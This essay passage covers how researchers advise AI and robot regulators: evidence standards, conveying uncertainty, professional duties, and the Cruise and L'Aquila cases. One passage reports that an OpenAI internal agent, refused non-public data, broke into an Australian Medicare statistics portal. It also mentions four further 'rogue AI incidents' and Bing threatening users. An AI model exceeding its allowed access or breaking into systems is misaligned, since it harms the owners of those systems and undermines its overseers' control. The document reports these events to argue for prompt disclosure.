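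She also argues that adding choices does not always serve the public. In 1984 a British commission chaired by Mary Warnock proposed a single limit of 14 days for research on human embryos, and people with opposing values could accept it. A panel on humanoids might do more good by agreeing on one minimum test for falls than by listing nine options. Pielke allows for this, since he says brokers are sometimes unnecessary and a healthy system needs people in all four roles. But that does little to help an individual researcher choose a role.

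Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, borrows another role from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. A thoughtful partisan openly supports certain interests but uses expertise to find solutions that opponents can accept. Dotson's model is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, whose scientists help firms find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals without first having to prove how much harm the chemicals do. Similarly, a researcher who favours certification could work with robot makers to develop a fall test cheap enough that they stop opposing certification.

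### Does arguing for a policy cost credibility?

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they fear that people will trust them less. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 996 Dutch adults. Some read a scientist's neutral text about replacing garden tiles with plants, and others read a version in which the scientist urged everyone to remove their tiles. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, particularly in seeming to care about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action.

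However, few people feel strongly about garden tiles. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scientists lost credibility only when they argued for a very specific or highly controversial policy, and compulsory certification could be both. *Values in environmental research*, which reports two experiments from 2017, found that scientists who state their values may lose some credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values. *Science shouldn't be political* concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement to preserve public trust.

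That seems too strict for advice to regulators, who often want to know what a researcher would do in their place. The experiments also tested members of the public, and officials who deal with advocates every day may react differently. A researcher can reasonably answer the factual question first, then recommend a policy and state the value judgment behind it: "I would require certification, because I think the risk to children matters more than a year's delay." An official who disagrees about the delay can still use the facts.

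### How much evidence should regulators wait for?

Anyone who argues for certification will soon hear that there is too little evidence for it. Few humanoid robots are used in homes yet, so there have been few opportunities for them to injure anyone there.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each (the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology), a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

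The case for this is strongest when a rule is expensive and hard to reverse. If a government required every household humanoid to pass a costly collision test, but most injuries turned out to come from falls, makers would have spent their money on the wrong protection. Officials might also be slow to admit the mistake.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of a rare disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. A regulator that acts only on existing evidence will therefore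 neglect some risks because nobody has studied them, or because those who have will not share the results.

Casper and colleagues also point to industries that called for more evidence to delay rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later described the demand for scientific proof as a formula for inaction.

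These precedents are good evidence that people can misuse a call for evidence, but they are less useful for deciding what to do when the evidence really is missing. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor who testified a year later was disputing evidence that already existed. There is little evidence yet about household humanoids. The warnings also proved right in all of these examples, and a fair test would include some that proved wrong.

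The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

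They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, records of shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added state-level versions of several.

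Outside certification of humanoids combines the two kinds of rule. If makers only have to commission an independent assessment and send it to the authority, the rule mainly produces evidence, and it closely resembles one of the 15 goals. If the robot also has to pass, the rule restricts what people can buy, and the authority must know enough to set a pass mark. An authority could start by requiring assessments and later use the results to set that mark.

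Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. That is plausible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but less so for a robot maker with 20 employees. Regulators also have to spend time reading the reports.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group had also called for incident reporting, evaluations and a registry, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In a 2025 article in *Science*, a slightly larger version of Bommasani's group argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Both groups could therefore support compulsory accident reports for humanoids now. They still differ on how much proof a government needs before it restricts a product. A rule made too early may prove useless,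 but waiting may leave people exposed to harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors did not disclose their ties to AI businesses in the 2024 article. This is a good reason to check its argument more carefully, but the argument could still be right.

### Ranges, and words such as "likely"

Researchers may hesitate to admit uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this concern. In the first, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, 1,484,000. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain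 and could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for people who saw the number alone, 4.31 for those who saw it with a range and 3.51 for those who saw it with a vague statement of uncertainty. Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article, and a range around the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust.

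Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The figure was the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care, given as 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving this wide range reduced trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both.

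These studies measured the public's trust, not the quality of officials' decisions, so they support giving ranges mainly by removing a reason to avoid them. They also show that a range needs some explanation. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width, people hardly changed how uncertain they thought the number was. Adding the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as uncertain.

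Readers can misread words for probability without realizing it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probabilities they took the IPCC's terms to mean. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Printing a numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to the intended meaning. A separate conversion table helps only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

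Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales. "Likely" means 66–90% on EFSA's, 66–100% on the IPCC's and 60–90% on NATO's. Experts may not follow any of them. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some may have considered 10% high because avalanches are rare. A robot engineer could easily call a collision "likely" for the same reason, even if it might happen only once in 200 days.

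An adviser should therefore put the number in the sentence itself. Consider this warning about an imaginary robot: "The robot may occasionally fail to notice people." An official cannot tell from it whether to expect one failure a day or one in ten years. A usable version could be:

> In 2,000 trials at our laboratory in October 2026, the robot failed to stop for a dummy hand six times, or 3 in 1,000. The true rate in these conditions is probably between 1 and 7 in 1,000 (95% confidence, if the trials were independent). We tested only software version 4.2, in good light. We would withdraw this estimate if the maker changed the camera model, or if the robot failed five or more times in another 200 trials.

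The last condition lets the official find out whether the estimate is wrong. Even if the true rate were 7 in 1,000, five or more failures in 200 trials would happen only about 1% of the time.

### Reassurance on the experts' behalf: L'Aquila

Careful wording does not help if someone else tells the public what the experts think. In early 2009 many small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local laboratory technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, arranged for members of its scientific advisory body, the Major Risks Commission, to meet there on 31 March. In a phone call the day before, which investigators recorded, he called the meeting a media operation to calm the public.

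At the meeting, officials asked the scientists whether the tremors meant a larger earthquake was coming. According to the minutes, they replied that small tremors were not a reliable sign of one. Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out.

The public heard a much more comforting message. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists generally reject that reasoning. De Bernardinis also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

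On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims used to go outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge explained that their offence was assessing the risk superficially, not failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction because of his reassurances, but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

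The six experts convicted in the L'Aquila case were acquitted two years later, so the case is poor evidence that scientists risk prison for honest uncertainty. It does show that an official who wants to calm the public may speak for the experts before they have met, and that "unlikely" may become "no danger". Before a robot trial, an adviser can ask to see what the authority will tell the families and insist that it mentions the remaining risk. If the authority still announces that experts have found the robot safe, the adviser should correct this publicly and at once, since people may already be relying on it.

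### Reporting disagreement

Advisers can also give officials a false impression by playing down their disagreements. The International AI Safety Report, whose latest full edition came out in February 2026, describes disagreements instead of settling them by vote. On the risk that people could lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in.

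The phrase "some experts" keeps minority views visible, but it could mean three people or three hundred. An adviser to a single authority can be more precise. On certification, for example, an adviser could write, "Seven of the nine engineers we consulted think laboratory tests of falls are a good guide to falls at home. Two disagree because homes have stairs and pets. Records of 500 falls in real homes would probably settle the question."

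In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but argues that nobody is responsible for helping AI researchers reach agreement. He proposes giving this job to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. NeurIPS could try a year-round working group, a special track for papers such as surveys of researchers' views, and conference debates with surveys before and after.

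Bommasani would start with questions that depend mainly on science. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the riskiest models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers have not agreed which evaluations qualify. His model is the IPCC, whose authors discuss a question until they agree, rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out the competing interpretations. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. NeurIPS could copy most of this process. However, Budescu and colleagues found that people misread the IPCC's standard terms, so NeurIPS should add numbers to them.

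Bommasani expects some researchers to object that they disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. Industry influence is a harder problem, because AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding and many of its participants. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to somebody else, while a consensus on compute thresholds would affect almost every company involved.

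Consensus can also hide the dangers regulators most need to hear about. Critics of the IPCC argue that it favours expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel on humanoid robots could similarly agree on the average number of falls but leave out one member's worry that a faulty update could make thousands of robots fall on the same day.

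## What professional duties does a researcher take on when advising?

Officials usually can't repeat the experiments behind a researcher's advice, so they have to trust the researcher. Professional codes set out what the researcher owes in return. The two most relevant codes come from professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE, which serves electrical and electronic engineers. ACM (2018) groups its principles under general ethics, professional responsibilities and leadership. IEEE rewrote its much shorter Code of Ethics in 2020 as ten promises.

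Neither code has much force of its own. ACM intends its code for everyone who works in computing, including students, and calls it a "basis for remediation when violations occur". But ACM and IEEE can each discipline only their own members, and the most severe penalty is expulsion. Nobody needs a licence to do AI research, so someone expelled from both societies could still advise a regulator. A code matters more when a contract or an expert panel's terms adopt it, or when a court uses it as evidence of what a careful professional would do.

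Some laws impose similar duties. Giving US federal investigators a false record is a crime, and the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The company pays that fine, not the researcher who drafted the answer.

### Competence

Under the IEEE and ACM codes, members should take on only work they are competent to do. IEEE allows a less qualified member to accept a task after fully disclosing the relevant limitations. ACM expects members who discover a gap in their expertise during the work to tell the employer or client.

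Suppose a product-safety authority asks a language-model expert whether a care robot is safe around frail people. The expert can explain why the planning model might misread an instruction and why an update could change its behaviour, but probably doesn't know how often the brakes fail or how hard the arm can press on someone's ribs. Refusing to answer would protect the expert, but the authority may have nobody else to ask.

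Dividing the question would be more helpful. The expert could report how often the planner chose a wrong action in tests, and let a machine-safety engineer, preferably one they can name, judge whether the scanner stops the arm in time. The expert has to make this distinction because an official may think both questions are about AI. Machine-safety engineers can overreach too. One who has certified factory arms for 20 years may assume that two copies of a neural network fail independently, as two switches would.

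### Candour, and the Cruise robotaxi

Under ACM's code, members should tell the people concerned everything relevant about what a system can and can't do and what might go wrong. IEEE members promise to be honest and realistic in their claims. An accident in San Francisco shows how a company can fall short of these standards without lying outright in a meeting.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). It braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a collision from the side, and the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

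Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. At 3:45 on the morning after the accident, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the taxi seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before the company briefed officials that day. Notes from a preparatory meeting record a company lawyer's view that the movement was the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer in case someone asked about it.

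But the team did not plan to raise it. Cruise's practice was to play a video, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself", and then wait for questions. The director tried to play it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety agency, but his internet connection kept failing. At least two witnesses recalled that he once paused the video at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it. During the discussion, somebody said that a car should never drive on while a person is trapped under it. Witnesses disagree about who said this first, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the taxi had done so.

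Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a similar meeting an hour after NHTSA's, and its officials say the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full version, but a forensic check of the director's computer was inconclusive. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and Cruise did not send the DMV the full video for ten days.

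Cruise's written reports were worse. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first report mainly to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and its account ended with the impact. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It mentioned the dragging only in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

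The video would have been an inadequate disclosure even with a perfect connection. The full recording was 45 seconds long, had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, and Quinn Emanuel located the dragging in one of them. A viewer who has just watched a car hit a woman may not be looking at that view. The video also could not show why the taxi moved. The reason mattered more to a regulator than the movement itself, because every other Cruise taxi might have made the same mistake. Cruise's own staff had already identified the most important fact, but the company waited for questions and left officials to discover it for themselves.

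Two sentences would have been enough: "After it stopped, the car moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. We don't yet know why." Cruise's engineers were still analysing the cause that morning, so the second sentence would have been true, and their uncertainty was no reason to leave out the dragging. What an agency learned depended partly on whether the internet connection let the video play properly. It did later that day for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

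Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news stories that had wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM, and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

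Ten months later, Cruise resolved a criminal charge of providing NHTSA with a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, though the charge concerned a written record, while the firm relied heavily on the attempts to show the video, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Which account is right matters little for an adviser, because NHTSA left the meeting without the key fact either way.

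The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four of its earlier crash reports. The criminal case cost Cruise another $500,000 under a three-year agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024), and the utilities commission approved a settlement of $112,500. The payments totalled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of GM's size. Losing the permit did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver in the city where it had started. An official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office criticised the company and its employees for their "lack of candor", according to NBC Bay Area's *Cruise admits to filing false report*.

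### Disclosure of interests

The ACM and IEEE codes both cover perceived conflicts of interest as well as real ones. ACM members should be open about anything that might undermine their independence, and IEEE members should avoid conflicts where possible and disclose the rest to those affected. Examples include fees, shares and the hope of a job. A researcher who invented a test that a regulator is thinking of requiring should disclose that too. The EU's Scientific Panel bars its members from some ties altogether.

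A harder case is a university laboratory that takes no money from a developer but gets free computing time from it. If a regulator asks the laboratory's head for an opinion on that developer's model, the head can't easily avoid the conflict of interest, because a researcher without the computing time might not have been able to test the model at all.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Estimating the value of coins is very different from assessing robot safety, but the result is a reason to give the authority evidence it can check.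 The head of the laboratory could supply the raw test results and suggest a second reviewer who has no tie to the developer.

### Confidentiality

ACM members should not disclose confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the ACM's code. Even then, they should disclose it only to the appropriate authorities. The joint ACM/IEEE-CS *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* protects confidences only where this is consistent with the law and the public interest.

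Suppose a researcher tests a planning model under a non-disclosure agreement and finds that it sometimes ignores the word "stop". A year later, a regulator asks the same researcher about a household robot that uses this model. Describing the fault could break the agreement, but calling the robot safe would mislead the regulator. Declining to answer without giving a reason could also mislead the regulator, who might assume there was nothing to report.

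The researcher can tell the authority that they have relevant information from confidential work and that it should ask to see the developer's tests of stop commands. This hints at the problem, and a strict reading of the confidentiality agreement might forbid even that. If people are in immediate danger, the duty to warn should take priority over confidentiality. Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by insisting, before they sign, on a clause that lets them report safety problems to regulators.

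### Correction

IEEE members promise to acknowledge and correct errors. Under ACM's code, people who cause harm unintentionally should undo or reduce it as far as they can. For an adviser, this means telling everyone who received the wrong advice, even officials who have since changed posts, and telling those officials' successors.

Cruise failed in this duty as well. Soon after midday on 3 October, its engineers showed senior managers a chart of the taxi's second movement. The meetings with NHTSA and the DMV had ended by then, and several employees knew that the video had failed. Cruise could have corrected the morning's omission by phoning each agency, but nobody did. Three weeks later, it was still claiming in public that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video.

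Advisers face a harder decision when new evidence casts doubt on their advice without showing that it was wrong. Suppose a researcher told an authority that a robot fails to stop about 3 times in 1,000, and another laboratory then reports 6 in 1,000 for a similar model. The authority is likely to stop reading the researcher's letters if they report every such result, but waiting for certainty may delay a warning until after somebody has been hurt. A workable rule is to write at once if the new result could change the authority's decision, even if the result may turn out to be mistaken. This rule is easier to follow if the adviser said in the original advice what result would lead them to withdraw it.

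### Warning of danger, and the Medicare breach

IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public. Under ACM's code, members should report signs of risk and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. According to the code, they should examine the situation before reporting, because careless reports can themselves cause harm.

The main issue in an Australian case was how long that examination may take. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails and messages that a minister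 released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 9 |

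OpenAI was reasonably candid in its email. It explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, listed what the model had read, and said a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. But it sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and government staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

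According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its agent's access to the portal and for its own response. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

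Waiting for a full account was a poor reason for the delay. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server that others might also have found, and the agency could not close it because it did not know about it. A short warning in August would have done little harm even if mistaken, since the agency might have taken a statistics page offline for a day. A researcher has better grounds for a few days of checking when a false alarm would be expensive, for example if it led to the recall of thousands of robots, but can still tell the authority privately that they are checking.

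A duty to warn also achieves little if nobody looks for the danger. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. In October it disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

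Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator with power to penalise companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The laws could be introduced from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Officials have also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

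### Would EU law have required an earlier report?

Suppose the portal had belonged to a French health agency. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads program files and a list of documents on a statistics server probably causes none of these. If it had opened patients' records, the case for reporting it would have been much stronger.

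The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for a first report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

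If the breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. It could not have waited for a complete investigation, because the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. But the Code does not define "serious" in this context, and a company could argue that a breach with minor consequences doesn't qualify.

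OpenAI could also have argued that the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument would be weaker if the agent ran on a model the company already sold. The deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so OpenAI would not have missed them during the first 54 days.

Even a report filed on time would have gone to the AI Office, not the French agency. EU cybersecurity law requires many public bodies to report significant incidents within 24 hours of learning of them, but an agency cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. Researchers who advise the Commission could propose requiring developers to also warn any organisation whose system their model has entered.

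An injury caused by a robot would be easier to classify, but the model provider and the robot's maker would have different reporting duties. If a household robot dragged someone across a room, the harm would probably count as serious. A model provider with systemic-risk duties would have 15 days to report once it knew that its model was involved. The robot's maker would have no duty to report the incident under the AI Act, because the matching rules for machinery await the Commission's delegated acts. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require makers to tell national authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a non-compliant machine presents a risk. A maker could still avoid reporting by calling the accident a freak event and the machine compliant.

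### Researchers inside AI companies

Employees of AI laboratories have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about a danger. They owe their employer some loyalty, but that does not extend to misleading a regulator. A company is entitled to protect its trade secrets and choose who speaks for it, so an employee who advises a regulator should make clear whether they speak for the company or themselves. The director who played Cruise's video had reported the dragging to his colleagues hours before and could easily have told NHTSA about it, but he did not.

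Non-disclosure agreements can last long after a job ends. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Owning shares creates a conflict of interest even without such a threat. An employee who owns $2 million of stock would lose $100,000 if a new rule cut the company's value by 5%. Most people would struggle to ignore that loss while advising on the rule. Employees should disclose that they own shares and, ideally, roughly how much the shares matter to them.

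Both California and the EU now protect people who report dangers at AI companies, but the two laws protect different people:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| Who has protection | Employees of the largest models' developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders |
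| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU law, including product-safety law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | The company or an authority; the public only in certain conditions |

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports and from punishing employees who make them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. However, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident of certain kinds. The main protection therefore doesn't cover an engineer who believes that a robot could crush one child. It also doesn't cover contractors or university researchers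 who test the company's models. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, but many dangerous designs are legal.

The EU directive covers more people and overrides non-disclosure agreements when the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If a company dismisses someone after a report, it must prove it had another reason. People can report to an authority without trying the company's own channel first. They can go to the press only if the authority has failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if a report to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

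The EU protection also depends on a breach, so the directive might not help an employee who sincerely believes that a model is dangerous when the company has complied with every rule. Since national courts enforce the directive, an employee in San Francisco with an American contract may find that the AI Office can receive a report but cannot save their job. The codes add very little. The IEEE Code of Conduct (2014) forbids retaliation against people who report misconduct, but it binds IEEE members, not the companies that employ them.

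Before reporting anything, an employee should ask a lawyer which law applies and keep a dated record of what they told their managers. They should send the authority only the confidential material it needs to understand the danger.

### Does the adviser share responsibility for the rule?

Suppose an authority allows a robot into homes on a researcher's advice, and the robot injures a child.

On one view, the official who made the decision is responsible for its outcome. Officials, unlike advisers, have legal authority, answer to elected politicians and weigh the adviser's evidence against costs and other advice. If advisers had to answer for every outcome, they would protect themselves by exaggerating risks or refusing to help, and regulators would depend even more on companies.

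This view works well when the official understood the advice and could have rejected it, but fails when the official had no realistic way to check it. For example, the aviation officials who approved pilot training for the 737 MAX could not weigh a software change that nobody had told them about. The view also works poorly when a researcher on secondment writes the rule and a busy official signs it.

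On the opposing view, advisers take on a duty of care when they can foresee that someone will rely on them. English law took a step in this direction in 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. An advertising agency had lost £17,000 after a bank gave it a careless reference for a client. The judges held that people with special skill can be liable for careless advice if they know that someone will rely on it, but the bank escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility. The philosopher Heather Douglas makes the broader moral argument that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong, and that their job does not excuse recklessness or negligence.

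Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, however. Anyone who publishes a paper on robot falls can foresee that a regulator might cite it, perhaps for a robot the paper never considered. English judges faced a similar problem in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), in which investors sued a company's auditors after relying on its accounts to buy shares. The investors lost because the auditors had prepared their report for a different purpose. Both cases concern financial losses between private parties, so they are a limited guide to a researcher's legal position towards a regulator, but the distinction is useful in ethics too. A researcher who answers an authority's specific question invites it to rely on the answer, whereas one who writes a paper for other scientists does not.

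The view is also hard to apply to shared work. If 60 experts contribute to an opinion, each can say it would have been the same without them. But each still chose to put their name to it, so an expert who disagrees should ask to have their dissent recorded.

The more plausible position is that researchers are responsible for their advice and officials for their decisions. If a researcher reported that a robot's scanner missed crawling children and the authority allowed the robot into families' homes anyway, the authority is responsible for any resulting injury. If the researcher knew about the fault and didn't report it, much of the responsibility is theirs, even though an official approved the robot. If the researcher tested carefully and nobody could reasonably have found the fault, they are not to blame, but they must help correct the mistake. The researcher bears more responsibility when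 the authority has no other source of information, and when the researcher recommends a decision as well as supplying facts.

### A checklist for advisers

Before giving advice:

- Find out what the authority has to decide, who will decide it, and when.
- Separate the questions you can answer from those that need another expert.
- List your money, shares, access and other ties to anyone the decision affects.
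- Check that your contracts let you report a safety problem to a regulator.

While giving it:

- State the most important fact first, in words, even if a video or a table also contains it.
- Say what you don't know, and don't hold back a fact because its cause is still unclear.
- If you hold relevant information that you can't share, say so and suggest whom to ask.
- Make sure the person who decides has received the advice and understood it.

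Afterwards:

- Keep a dated copy of the advice and the evidence behind it.
- If new evidence could change the decision, tell the authority at once.
- If someone may be in danger, warn a person who can act, and call if an email gets no reply.
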